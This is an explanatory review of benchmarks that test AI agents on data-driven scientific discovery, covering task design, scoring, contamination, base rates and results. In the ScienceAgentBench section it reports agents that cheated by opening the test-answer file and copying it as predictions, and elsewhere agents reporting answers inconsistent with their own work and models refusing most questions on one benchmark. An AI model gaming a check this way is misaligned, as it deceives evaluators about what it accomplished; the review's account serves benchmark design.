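# Benchmarks for AI agents that derive scientific insights from data

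## What a data-driven discovery benchmark consists of

Data-driven discovery means using data, either existing or collected along the way, to search for and check a scientific claim. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and since 2024 researchers have built many to measure how well artificial intelligence does data-driven discovery. They test agents, which are language models that work in a loop, running code or tools and reading the results before they answer. The software that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure is called a scaffold. A score reflects both the model and its scaffold, because the same model may do better or worse with a different one.

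An invented case will help to keep things concrete. An agronomist has a file on 200 field plots. For each plot it lists the fertiliser dose (between 0 and 200 kilograms per hectare), the season's rainfall in millimetres, and the crop yield in tonnes per hectare. Yield climbs with the first doses and levels off at high ones. Suppose that the benchmark's makers generated the numbers themselves, from this rule plus random scatter of about 0.3 tonnes:

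yield = 1 + 3 × (1 − e^(−dose/50)) + 0.004 × rainfall

With 500 millimetres of rain, an unfertilised plot yields 3 tonnes on average. The first 100 kilograms of fertiliser add 2.6 tonnes and the next 100 add about a third of a tonne. The agent receives the data file but not the rule behind these yields.

### The five parts

To turn these plots into a benchmark task, the makers must choose the data, the goal, what the agent must return, the scoring rule, and how to combine scores across tasks and trials.

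The data may be a fixed file, as here, or the agent may have to collect them. In *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025), the agent sets the inputs of a simulated physics experiment and reads the outputs. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) is closer to laboratory work. Its agent tests batches of designs on a limited budget and receives measurements grounded in published experiments. An agronomic version would let the agent choose the doses for next season's plots.

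The goal is a plain-language instruction that specifies what the agent must return, such as a program, a verdict, a formula or a written report. Most scoring rules compare this output with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct. The reference answer can come from a published study, an expert, or the rule that generated the data. The makers know the true answer only in the last case. A published result may be wrong, or may be one of several defensible conclusions.

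A script can check a number, but it can't recognise that "extra fertiliser stops raising yield above 150 kilograms" and "yield plateaus at high doses" mean nearly the same thing. Benchmark makers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, to grade written answers. Judges make mistakes, and some benchmark makers measure how often. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared its judges with the majority view of five domain experts, on 135 items per judge. The judges' agreement with the majority view fell within the range of agreement among the experts themselves.

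The agent may also be able to answer without analyzing the data, because the task's answer or source study was in its model's training data. This is called contamination. A model trained on agronomy textbooks can write that yields level off at high doses without opening the file. Huang and colleagues tested for this by giving fourteen models a description of each formula's input and output variables, but no data, and asking for the formula. All fourteen models wrote 11 of the 118 formulas correctly in at least three of five tries, the threshold for counting a formula as known. No model met that threshold for 46 of the formulas.

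How benchmark makers combine scores can change what a result means. A trial is one complete, independent attempt at one task. If an agent solves the fertiliser task in one of three trials, its success rate on that task is one third, but makers who count only the best of the three will record a pass. Makers who measure several qualities must also decide whether a high score on one can offset a low score on another. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) does not allow this in its simulated worlds, where an agent passes only if the law it proposes predicts the motion of unseen particles and its explanation also scores well.

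### Searching for a claim and verifying one

In a verification task, the agent is given a claim and must decide whether the data support it, for example whether the 200 plots show that each extra kilogram of fertiliser adds less yield above 100 kilograms than below. A search task provides only the data and a question, and the agent must come up with the claim itself. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a collection of tasks drawn largely from published papers, covers both.

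An agent that searches for insights must also verify each candidate it finds, and testing many candidates raises the risk of a false positive. If an agent independently tests twenty false claims at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single false claim specified beforehand. An agent that searches widely and reports its best find must therefore apply a stricter test than one that starts from a given claim.

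An agent can also be better at one of the two skills than at the other. Huang and colleagues scored the intermediate formulas that agents tried before submitting an answer. Weaker models had proposed formulas as good as those of the leading models, but then submitted worse ones.

### From BACON to language agents

Programs that search for laws are much older than language models. *LLM4SR* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models in research, traces computer-assisted discovery back to the Automated Mathematician and BACON, two programs from the 1970s. BACON looked for numerical laws.

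*Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes the few rules that BACON needed. If two quantities rise together, the program defines their ratio and examines it. If one rises as the other falls, it defines their product. If a quantity stays nearly constant, it proposes that the quantity always has that value. In the paper's example, a table lists six falling times T and distances D. Distance rises with time, so the program forms D/T. This ratio also rises with time, from 0.98 to 5.89, so the program divides by T again. The result, D/T², stays between 9.75 and 9.83 in every row, so the program proposes that it is constant, which is a form of Galileo's law of falling bodies. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* (Langley, 1979) had already listed versions of the ideal gas law, Kepler's third law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law among the program's rediscoveries.

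These demonstrations could have become a benchmark, with the textbook law as the reference answer, but they were easier than research. Langley and Zytkow call the falling-body data idealised. People chose the variables and suggested the values to try, and BACON did not adapt its experiments to what it had observed. It was also poor at working out where a law stops holding. For example, a law about mixing warm and cold liquids fails once one of them freezes. Langley and Zytkow nevertheless already distinguished discovery from ordinary curve fitting, which predicts the data directly without defining new concepts.

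Equation finding later gained proper test sets as symbolic regression, the search for a formula's shape as well as its coefficients. The standard methods generate candidate formulas by random mutation and recombination. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the main collections: a 2020 set of 100 physics equations named after Richard Feynman; SRBench (2021), which combined these with equations for systems that change over time; and SRSD (2022), which drew the data points from physically meaningful ranges. These were fair tests for algorithms with no built-in knowledge of physics, but a language model has usually seen the equations in training. When Shojaee and colleagues ran one on the Feynman problems, the error dropped abruptly within the first few iterations. That looks like recall, because a real search would reduce the error gradually.

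Once agents could write and run their own analysis code, data-driven discovery came to cover more than finding equations. Luo and colleagues credit Majumder and colleagues with the current idea of data-driven discovery, which is to find hypotheses in any discipline from existing experimental data. The phrase is older; Langley used it in the title of a 1981 article on physical laws. Benchmarks for agents that write their own code began to appear in 2024, including DiscoveryBench in July and *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) in October. *ScienceAgentBench* takes its coding tasks from scientists' published analyses.

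### One set of plots, five tasks

Almost any of these designs could use the 200 plots. Suppose one agent attempts five versions of the task and each time fits a flexible curve, here a fourth-degree polynomial in dose with a separate term for rainfall.

**A prediction program.** The agent must write a program that predicts yield, and it passes if the typical error on 40 held-back plots is below 0.4 tonnes. A fourth-degree polynomial that meets the true curve at doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 kilograms stays within 0.02 tonnes of it between those doses. The agent's fit to the other 160 plots will be a little rougher, but the curve's error is far smaller than the scatter in the data, and the agent passes. Many ScienceAgentBench tasks also require a program whose output must clear a threshold.

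A benchmark question can ask the agent to judge a **yes-or-no hypothesis**, such as the claim that a kilogram of fertiliser adds less yield above 100 kilograms than below. For such questions, P-Bench, the test set in *Fisher-R1* (2026), requires a statistical method, a decision, and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The agent's polynomial curve does bend, but flexible curves also bend to follow chance variation, and the bend alone doesn't provide a p-value. If the claim is instead that doses above 200 kilograms reduce yield, the correct answer is that the data cannot settle it, because no plot received such a dose. An agent that relies on its curve will wrongly answer yes, because the polynomial turns downward at about 200. *BioDSA-1K* (2025), which takes its hypotheses from published biomedical studies, includes cases of this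 kind by design.

A task may require the agent to find a hypothesis. The agent gets only a question, such as how fertiliser relates to yield on a set of plots. The reference answer is that yield rises with dose up to about 150 kilograms and hardly at all after that. Five polynomial coefficients would not answer the question, so the agent has to put its curve into words. If it reports that yield peaks at 200 kilograms and then declines, it has the right variables but the wrong relationship. DiscoveryBench tasks work this way, and an LLM judge compares the agent's statement with the reference answer.

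When the task is to recover an equation, a polynomial can have excellent data fidelity on the field plots, meaning that its predictions are close to the measured values. It still fails on symbolic accuracy, which requires the same mathematical form as the true rule. It fails worse on out-of-domain data, which is test data from outside the range the agent was given. With 500 millimetres of rain and 300 kilograms of fertiliser, the true rule gives 6.0 tonnes and the polynomial 4.4. At 400 kilograms, the polynomial gives a yield of minus 6.5 tonnes. Replacing the true rule's exponential term with 3.7 × dose/(dose + 45) gives a formula that levels off, stays within about 0.15 tonnes of the truth over the observed doses and predicts a believable 6.3 tonnes at 400 kilograms, but its form is still wrong. Whether that should count as a failure depends on what the benchmark's makers want an equation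 for.

**An open request for insight.** The agent is asked to explain what governs yield here and to support the explanation. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores such work against questions written with domain experts. One question for the plots might be whether the explanation establishes that fertiliser stops raising yield at the same dose in wet and dry seasons, which is true under the hidden rule. The agent's curve, with its separate rainfall term, assumes this without testing it. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) has no fixed answer to match, and its judge weighs the evidence for whatever the agent claims. That evidence could include shuffling the doses among the plots to confirm that the bend disappears, or checking whether the wetter plots had also received more fertiliser, but the flexible-curve agent did neither.

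An agent could fit a curve, notice the plateau and go on to test it, but the first version of the task gives it no reason to. Real agents show a similar gap between prediction and explanation. Wiemann and colleagues found that the model with the lowest prediction error did not give the best explanations, and in EurekaBench the strongest agents came close to human scientists on prediction but were far behind them on insight.

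### The main benchmarks

The table runs roughly from tightly specified tasks to open-ended ones. "Graded" means the makers award points on a scale and set no single pass mark.

| Benchmark | What the agent returns | Where the reference answer comes from | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues | A Python program | Code released with peer-reviewed papers | The program's output meets a criterion specific to the task |
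| P-Bench, *Fisher-R1* | A statistical method, a p-value and a decision | A standard analysis from a journal or course notes | The p-value and decision match a hidden key |
| *BioDSA-1K* | A verdict on a stated hypothesis, with the analysis behind it | Conclusions of published biomedical studies | The verdict fits the study's evidence, or the agent recognises that the data are insufficient |
| *DiscoveryBench* | A hypothesis in words | Workflows that the makers replicated from papers, plus synthetic data | Graded: an LLM judge compares context, variables and relationship |
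| LLM-SRBench, Shojaee and colleagues | An equation | Known equations in unfamiliar form, or known terms mixed with invented ones | Same mathematical form as the true equation; data fidelity reported as well |
| NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues | An equation, after experiments | Physical laws that the makers altered | Mathematical equivalence, ignoring the values of constants |
| SciLaws-Bench, Huang and colleagues | A formula | Published formulas as a baseline to beat, or a hidden variant of one | Graded: fit and scientific validity separately, or the share of hidden structure recovered |
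| DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues | An explanation and a law in code | The simulator's hidden law and an expert-written rubric | Low prediction error and a high explanation score together |
| Autonomous Science Bench, Wen and Liu | Chosen experiments and a predictive model | Published experiments | Promising designs among those measured, and an accurate ranking of unseen ones |
| EurekaBench, Geng and colleagues | A mechanism as explanation and code, with a log of experiments | Held-out data, and questions based on recent research and expert proposals | Graded on prediction and insight, with zero for breaking a basic scientific constraint |
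| *TruthInsightBench* | A report with the agent's own claims, code and results | No fixed answer; two hidden findings per task earn a small bonus | Graded: an LLM judge scores the evidence for each claim on 29 items |

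## Running a specified analysis and testing a stated hypothesis

In the first rows of the table, the agent is told what to predict, estimate or test and has to carry out the analysis. This makes scoring easier, because a script can often check the answer, but these tasks don't test whether an agent can pick a question worth asking.

### Programs that must meet a criterion

Chen and colleagues built ScienceAgentBench from the code that accompanied 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and neuroscience. For each of the 102 tasks, the agent gets a short instruction, a preview of the data files and, in some runs, advice from a subject expert, such as a formula or an example of how to use a software package. It returns a single, self-contained Python program. Trained annotators adapted the paper's code into a reference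 program for each task, which took about three hours per program.

Each task has its own pass criterion. In one, the agent must train a model on ClinTox, a dataset of drugs, to predict whether a drug is toxic and whether US regulators approved it. The program passes if its predictions reach a ROC-AUC of at least 0.77 on the test set. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In another task, the agent uses motion-sensor data to compute when people fell asleep and woke up, and its times must nearly equal the reference values. In a third, the agent looks for existing antiviral drugs that might treat COVID, and its top five must match the reference top five. In a fourth, the agent maps gaps in Toronto's fire-station coverage. GPT-4o, the LLM judge, compares the map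 with the reference figure three times, and the average score must be at least 60.

Any sufficiently accurate model passes the ROC-AUC threshold, whatever method it uses, but the top-five rule could fail a good model for swapping the fifth and sixth drugs.

Chen and colleagues report two main rates. The valid execution rate is the share of programs that run without errors and save their output under the right file name. The success rate is the share whose output also meets the criterion. A program that crashes therefore counts as a failure even if its method is sound. Rubrics give partial credit for five stages: loading the data, processing them, modelling or plotting, formatting the output and saving it. GPT-4o drafted the rubrics and experts revised them.

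Two people used these rubrics to rate each of the best agent's 102 programs, without knowing which had passed. Almost all successful programs got full marks for loading the data, while a quarter of the failed ones scored below 50 out of 100. Scores for formatting and saving did not distinguish the two groups. Many failures therefore began at the first steps. The rubrics are also biased toward the reference program's approach. A rater may wrongly deduct points if the agent uses a random forest, a simpler kind of model, where the reference uses a neural network, even though the results are equally good.

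In early tests, some agents that were asked to train a model cheated by opening the file with the test answers and copying them out as predictions. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the test answers with dummy values in tasks that involve training a model. Where possible, they also removed five random data points from each test set, so that memorised code that downloads the standard dataset returns predictions for the wrong set of cases and fails. An agent that has memorised which method the paper used can still apply it to the trimmed data.

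The table gives the 2024 success rates for three scaffolds, without expert advice. Each rate is based on the best of three runs per task. In direct prompting, the model writes the program once and never runs it. OpenHands provides a code interpreter, a command line and a web browser. With self-debug, the model can only run its program, read the errors and revise.

| Model (2024) | Direct prompting | OpenHands | Self-debug | Programs that ran, self-debug |
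|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.9% | 5.9% | 14.7% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 19.6% | 22.6% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 13.7% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.7% | 21.6% | 32.4% | 92.2% |
| o1-preview | 34.3% | not run | 42.2% | 92.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's programs ran 92 per cent of the time but met the criterion only 32 per cent of the time. The simplest scaffold with feedback beat the elaborate one for every model tested with both, and for Claude it cost a seventeenth as much. Expert advice raised Claude's success rate only to 34.3 per cent, a gain of two tasks, and the share of its programs that ran fell to 86.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the advice led models to use specialist packages incorrectly, when they would otherwise have used basic tools.

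Princeton University's HAL leaderboard has newer results on Chen and colleagues' tasks, covering models released up to August 2025. OpenAI's o3 leads with 33.3 per cent and GPT-5 scores 30.4 per cent, a difference of three tasks. Both use the self-debug scaffold. With a different scaffold, o3 scores 9.8 per cent at almost three times the cost, so the scaffold matters far more than the choice between these two models. HAL lists a single run for each agent, while the 2024 figures keep the best of three, so comparing them does not show that a year of new models brought no progress.

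A low score can also come from the test itself. HAL hosts a leaderboard for *CORE-Bench Hard*, a related benchmark on which agents reproduce published results from the paper's code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher after its scaffold used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the HAL team corrected a few grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

Terminal-Bench-Science tests 2026 models on 70 specified tasks that scientists drew from their own workflows. Claude Opus 5 led Terminal-Bench's first results with 30.0 per cent, based on three trials per task. On a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, scores 68.1 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 63.3 per cent. Scores still depend on the set-up. Snorkel lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 40 per cent, but OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the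 same model at 52.6 per cent.

### Long analyses with one checkable answer

Most of these programs are short; ScienceAgentBench's reference programs average 59 lines. An analyst who receives raw files from a clinic or laboratory has to make a series of judgements before computing anything, and a mistake in one of them can make all the later work wrong. *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), built for OpenAI, contains 103 problems of this kind, mainly in genetics. The instructions specify the exact quantity to estimate (the estimand), and the agent chooses the method.

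One problem concerns LDL cholesterol, which doctors measure to judge the risk of heart disease. The study invited 520 people and recorded 60 genetic variants for each. The agent must find the variant with the strongest link to LDL, estimate how much each copy of it changes a person's untreated LDL, and give the average untreated LDL of everyone invited. The files contain several traps:

- Some people take statins, which lower the measured value. For 100 of those who came to the clinic, a second file gives an earlier measurement without treatment. The agent must use these to estimate the untreated level of the others.
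- Only some of the invited people came, and those with high LDL were more likely to. The agent must give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely came.
- Two of the variants have faulty data, each with a different fault, and the agent must drop both before it looks for the strongest link.

An agent that does all this finds that variant 42 adds 9.96 milligrams per decilitre per copy and that the average is 123.09. If it handles the statins well but ignores who turned up, the average comes out too high, and even a careful final genetic analysis can't correct it. Li and Ho saw agents make this mistake by treating the absent people as ordinary missing data.

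Li and Ho count a choice in the analysis as a decision point only if a plausible wrong choice would change the result. The problems have between 3 and 13 decision points, with a median of 6. Problems with more decision points are harder because the chances of error compound. If choices were independent, an agent that made each one correctly 80 per cent of the time would solve 51 per cent of problems with 3 decision points, 26 per cent of those with 6 and 5 per cent of those with 13. Real choices are not independent, but Li and Ho did find that pass rates fell as the number of decision points rose, most steeply for the strongest models.

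They also read the models' accounts of their reasoning and found that agents usually noticed the warning sign but failed to act on it. In one problem, GPT-5.4 spotted that a variant's effect had the wrong sign and flipped it for its intermediate calculations, but reported the original sign in its answer. Because the grading is pass or fail, that run scores the same as one that went wrong at the first step.

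All the data are simulated, partly because analysts of real data can often defend more than one choice at each step. A benchmark that accepts a single answer would then fail some sound analyses, and would fail more of them as the chain of steps grew longer. BLADE, a 2024 benchmark, handles this by crediting several defensible analyses. Li and Ho instead planted evidence in the simulated data that rules out the alternatives, and they checked that plausible mistakes lead to clearly different numbers. The reference answer is the estimate that a correct analysis gets from the files, which can differ from the value set in the simulator. In the fertiliser example, each millimetre of rain adds 0.004 tonnes in the simulator, but if a correct analysis of the 200 plots gives 0.0043, answers should be graded against that estimate.

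In April 2026 Li and Ho wrote that each problem had a single defensible answer, but their sequel two months later, *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), weakens that claim. It drops three of the original 103 problems because of fatal flaws, substantially redesigns 54, partly to make them harder, and adds 29. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the resulting 129. One reviewer found that the reference answer to a problem about genetic correlation came from an improvised formula instead of the standard method the problem was supposed to involve. Another pointed out a reasonable way of handling uncertain ancestry that the grader would have failed. Li and Ho fixed both, but 47 problems have had no outside review, and some of the analyses marked as failures in April may have been sound.

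GPT-5.5 passed 25.0 per cent of the April problems at its highest reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 11.2 per cent. On the harder June set, GPT-5.5 dropped to 12.0 per cent, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached 28.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 16.0 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7 per cent with its reasoning turned off, so most of its score depends on extended reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 37.1 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In the same comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3 per cent, up from 28.7 per cent in June, so the new model's gain is about five points rather than the eight suggested by the June score.

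OpenAI wrote these problems and ran most of the tests itself. It argues in *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* that known targets allow a fixed, automatic grade, which avoids the variability of rubric scoring. This addresses bias in the grading but not in the choice of problems, which Li and Ho revised after watching leading models attempt them. They have given 50 unpublished problems to the firm Artificial Analysis for independent testing. OpenAI also left Anthropic's Claude Fable models out of its comparisons with rivals because those models refused most of the questions.

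Anthropic's BioMysteryBench uses real data with definite answers. According to Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by an independent testing company, the makers take a biological dataset, delete the notes on where the samples came from or what the experimenters did to them, and ask the agent to work out the missing information. In one task, the agent gets raw genetic readings from twelve samples and is told that the experimenters suppressed one gene in four of them and another gene in four more. It has to name both genes. The reference answer is a record of what someone did in the laboratory, so it doesn't depend on one analyst's choice of method, though it could still be wrong if someone mislabelled a tube.

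Up to five experts tried each task, and a task was labelled human-solvable if at least one succeeded. The remaining tasks may be very difficult, or their data may no longer contain enough information to identify the answer.

Early choices matter here too, partly because each run is limited to four hours and 200 turns. On the gene-suppression task, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of time, and Muse Spark accepted a weak match and named the wrong genes. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly after it looked at the raw files, fitted its method to the four available processor cores, and checked its candidates against the original readings.

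On 5 November 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1 per cent, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6 and GPT-6 Astra with 79.3. Each figure is the average of three complete runs with the same scaffold. Vals AI counts 56 failed trials for GPT-6 Astra, which implies 270 trials, or 90 tasks run three times each. On that count, Claude's lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is four trials. Each Claude attempt cost about eight times as much as one by GPT-6.1 Sol.

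GPT-6 Astra solves about four in five BioMysteryBench tasks but little more than a third of GeneBench-Pro. The subject areas overlap, so a good part of the difference probably comes from the kind of answer each benchmark requires. An agent that has to name a suppressed gene in BioMysteryBench can use a slightly crude method and still identify the right one. GeneBench-Pro requires a number within a narrow tolerance, and Li and Ho designed the problems so that a crude method would get it wrong.

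### Verdicts on a given hypothesis

*BioDSA-1K* is the largest collection of verification tasks discussed here, with 1,029 tasks from 329 published studies. The datasets come from cBioPortal, a public archive that links cancer data to the papers written about them. *BioDSA-1K* used GPT-4o to extract the conclusions, the evidence for them and the analysis behind that evidence from each paper's abstract. The model also wrote a plausible counter-hypothesis for each conclusion, so the test set contains both true and false claims. Tasks have an average of six tables, with an average of 879 columns per table.

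The agent writes and runs code, then labels the claim "true", "false" or "non-verifiable". "False" means that the dataset has the relevant variables and the evidence contradicts the claim. "Non-verifiable" means that the dataset lacks the variables needed to test it. For example, the claim that prostate cancers that have spread to the brain carry more mutations than those that have spread elsewhere is non-verifiable when the dataset doesn't record the number of mutations.

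The makers report two error rates. The Type I rate is the share of false hypotheses that the agent calls true, and the Type II rate is the share of true hypotheses that it calls false. On biomarker studies, an agent that used GPT-4o to write a single block of code had a Type I rate of 9.0 per cent and a Type II rate of 16.4 per cent. On genomics studies, an agent that used o3-mini to plan its analysis and revise it step by step had rates of 6.0 and 12.5 per cent. These results are from 2025, and both models are now old. The makers describe the agents as conservative because they missed true findings more often than they accepted false ones.

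Those error rates overstate how well agents perform, because agents can also answer "non-verifiable". An agent that gives this answer to a true hypothesis has missed it, but the answer counts as neither type of error. With a Type II rate of 16.4 per cent, an agent may therefore have recognised fewer than 83.6 per cent of the true hypotheses. An agent that always answered "non-verifiable" would make no errors of either type and would catch every claim that really is non-verifiable. It would do badly, though, on precision (the share of its "non-verifiable" verdicts that are right) and on a score for how much of the published evidence its analysis reproduced.

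### Questions the data cannot answer

The non-verifiable cases in *BioDSA-1K* are also fairly easy. They are claims from papers about other datasets, so an agent can often recognise one from a missing column. The claim that fertiliser doses above 200 kilograms reduce yield is harder to identify as non-verifiable, because the data include a dose column but no doses that high. Questions are harder still when the data are relevant but too few, or when an unmeasured second cause could explain the pattern.

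Bentham and Srikumar (2026) built *InfiniteScienceGym* to test a wider range of such questions. One program generates a research project from a random seed, with folders, file names and tables of data. A second program, with access to how the data were generated, writes questions about them and the correct answers. One question asks for the median amount of glucose left after a fermentation, using only certain files and rows. It becomes unanswerable if no rows meet the conditions, or if the glucose column holds categories that have no median. Questions can also be unanswerable because of missing variables, unmeasured causes, ambiguous definitions or samples too small to show an effect.

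Bentham and Srikumar asked five models 500 questions, each in four wordings. The best score was 44.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the three smaller open models, but many of the systems often gave confident answers to questions that the files could not settle, which Bentham and Srikumar call a major weakness. The worlds are artificial and were written by a small language model, so an empty filter may be a poor stand-in for the doubtful cases that a scientist meets. The strength of the design is that an agent that gives a number where none exists is unarguably wrong.

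Later models show the same tendency on real data. When Vals AI used a language model to sort the failed attempts on BioMysteryBench, most were confident wrong answers, and few expressed any uncertainty. OpenAI's models left questions open somewhat more often.

BioMysteryBench's scoring encourages guessing. A wrong answer and "I cannot tell" both score zero, so even a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost one point and an abstention scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only when the agent was more than 50 per cent sure. If a wrong answer lost four points, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. Including unanswerable questions in a benchmark partly discourages guessing without penalties, because "cannot be determined" is the right answer to those questions.

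### How many of the hypotheses are true

Even when the data can settle every hypothesis, accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the hypotheses are true. If 80 of the 100 hypotheses in a test set are true, a program that ignores the data and always answers "supported" scores 80 per cent.

An agent that does analyse the data might support 90 per cent of the true hypotheses (its sensitivity) and reject 60 per cent of the false ones (its specificity). It would get 72 of the 80 true hypotheses and 12 of the 20 false ones right, for a score of 84 per cent, only four percentage points higher than the program that never opened the file.

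Suppose a laboratory then uses this agent to screen 100 new ideas, of which 10 are true. The agent supports 9 of the true ideas and 36 (40 per cent) of the 90 false ones, so only 9 of its 45 "supported" verdicts are right.

| | 80 of 100 true | 10 of 100 true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses the agent supports | 72 | 9 |
| False hypotheses the agent supports | 8 | 36 |
| Share of "supported" verdicts that are right | 90% | 20% |
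| Agent's accuracy | 84% | 63% |
| Accuracy of always answering "supported" | 80% | 10% |

The agent is equally good in both columns. Only the base rate, the share of hypotheses that are true, has changed. With sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b, the share of "supported" verdicts that are right is

s × b / (s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b))

When true hypotheses are rare, the share of "supported" verdicts that are right depends mostly on specificity. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the agent would need a specificity of 97.5 per cent for four out of five of these verdicts to be right. With specificity still at 60 per cent, perfect sensitivity would raise the share only from 20 to about 22 per cent.

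A benchmark can measure specificity only on false hypotheses, so the 80 true ones don't help, and 20 false ones are too few for a precise estimate. If an agent rejects 12 of the 20, its true specificity could plausibly lie between about 36 and 81 per cent. In the screening example, between 14 and 34 per cent of its "supported" verdicts would then be right.

Published findings are a poor source of false hypotheses. Journals mostly print positive and clean results, as Bentham and Srikumar point out, and abstracts present the claims that worked. A test set drawn only from these findings would reward an agent for accepting every hypothesis. P-Bench partly avoids this by requiring the right p-value as well as the right decision, so an agent can't pass by always answering yes. *BioDSA-1K* addresses the problem by including counter-hypotheses. It also reports the two error rates separately, so readers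 can work out how an agent would perform with a different proportion of true hypotheses.

However, counter-hypotheses probably can't fully replace the false leads of real research. A counter-hypothesis contradicts a finding strong enough to publish, so the data will usually contradict it clearly. A false lead more often involves two unrelated variables, where a chance pattern can look like weak support. An agent could reject nearly all the counter-hypotheses and still mistake many of these chance patterns for real effects. The labels also follow the papers' conclusions, so an agent that correctly rejects a false published finding is marked wrong.

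Benchmark makers could produce false hypotheses more directly by shuffling the dose column among the 200 field plots. The file would keep every dose and every yield, but any remaining link between them would be due to chance. Makers could repeat this with many datasets to measure specificity precisely. However, shuffling would also remove misleading patterns that have real causes, such as wetter plots that happened to get more fertiliser, so makers would still need simulated data that includes such patterns.

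Unpublished results are another source, because no journal has filtered them and no model has been trained on them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a small internal OpenAI test that uses 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model is given a description of the experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. This tests prediction, since the model never analyses the results, and 21 cases are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate precisely. But the same approach would work for data analysis if laboratories supplied data from their failed ideas as well as their successful ones.

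## Finding a hypothesis in a dataset

DiscoveryBench leaves agents part of the work of choosing variables and proposing how they are related, rather than giving them a complete hypothesis to judge. Researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI released the benchmark in July 2024 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The two versions use different scoring formulas and report different scores for the same agents.

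### From a finding to a question

*DiscoveryBench* defines a hypothesis as a statement about the world that a program can label "supported" or "unsupported" by analysing a given dataset. Each hypothesis has three parts. The context sets its scope, such as men over 30 or, if there is no limit, the whole dataset. The variables are the things that interact, one of which is the target to be explained. The relationship says how they interact in that context, for example that one falls as the other rises.

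One finding in the benchmark is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on completing a college degree for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). Each task hides one part of a finding like this. In this case the hidden part is the relationship, and the question is how socioeconomic status affects degree completion for women compared with men. If a variable were hidden instead, the question might be "Which background factor affects degree completion more for women than for men?" The agent gets the question, the data files and a description of each column, and must return the whole hypothesis as a sentence. The original finding is the reference answer. Because one finding can produce several questions, the 239 test tasks based on real studies come from 144 distinct hypotheses.

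The question may not use the same words as the data. In one task, the question is how urban land use affected the invasion of introduced plants in Catalonia, and the agent has to work out that "land use" corresponds to the "habitat type" column.

A variable in one hypothesis can also be what another hypothesis explains. A hypothesis semantic tree represents this by placing the target variable at its root and the variables that explain it on the branches below. In one example, the root is how visible a galaxy is. Below it are the galaxy's distance from Earth and its colour, and below colour are the galaxy's size and the density of its stars. The top two levels give the hypothesis that a galaxy is harder to see when it is far away and blue light dominates. The colour branch gives another, that larger and less dense galaxies emit more visible blue light. A third skips colour and explains visibility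 by distance, size and density, and all three are true of the same data.

A task gets harder as the path from the available columns to the target gets longer. The benchmark includes an easy and a hard version of the task for some findings. For example, the file in the easy version includes body mass index, while the file in the hard version has only height and weight, and the agent must think of combining them. Nobody knows the full tree behind a real dataset, so the benchmark measures the difficulty of real tasks by the number of steps in the analysis that reproduces the finding.

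### Real and synthetic tasks

The 264 real tasks (25 for development and 239 for testing) come from studies in sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and meta-science (research about research). The makers used an analysis only if they could reproduce it in Python, and many of their attempts failed. Some tasks are based on previously unreported findings that emerged during this work. A model can't have read those findings in the source paper, but no peer reviewer has checked them.

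DiscoveryBench's tasks are spread very unevenly across fields. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eleven research benchmarks that includes DiscoveryBench, reports that 41.8 per cent of the 239 test tasks, or about 100, are in meta-science. Biology has about 16 tasks and economics about 12. DiscoveryBench lists only one meta-science paper among its sources, an analysis of large replication projects, so a model's overall score depends heavily on how well it handles the data from that paper.

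The 903 synthetic tasks have no source study. A language model names a field, such as ancient architecture, and writes a hypothesis for it. It then builds a tree of variables down from the target variable and, at each branching point, writes a line of code that computes the variable above from those below. The lowest variables get random values, and the code computes the rest from them. Irrelevant columns, noise and missing values are also added. Hiding some of the intermediate columns sets the difficulty, from 1 to 4.

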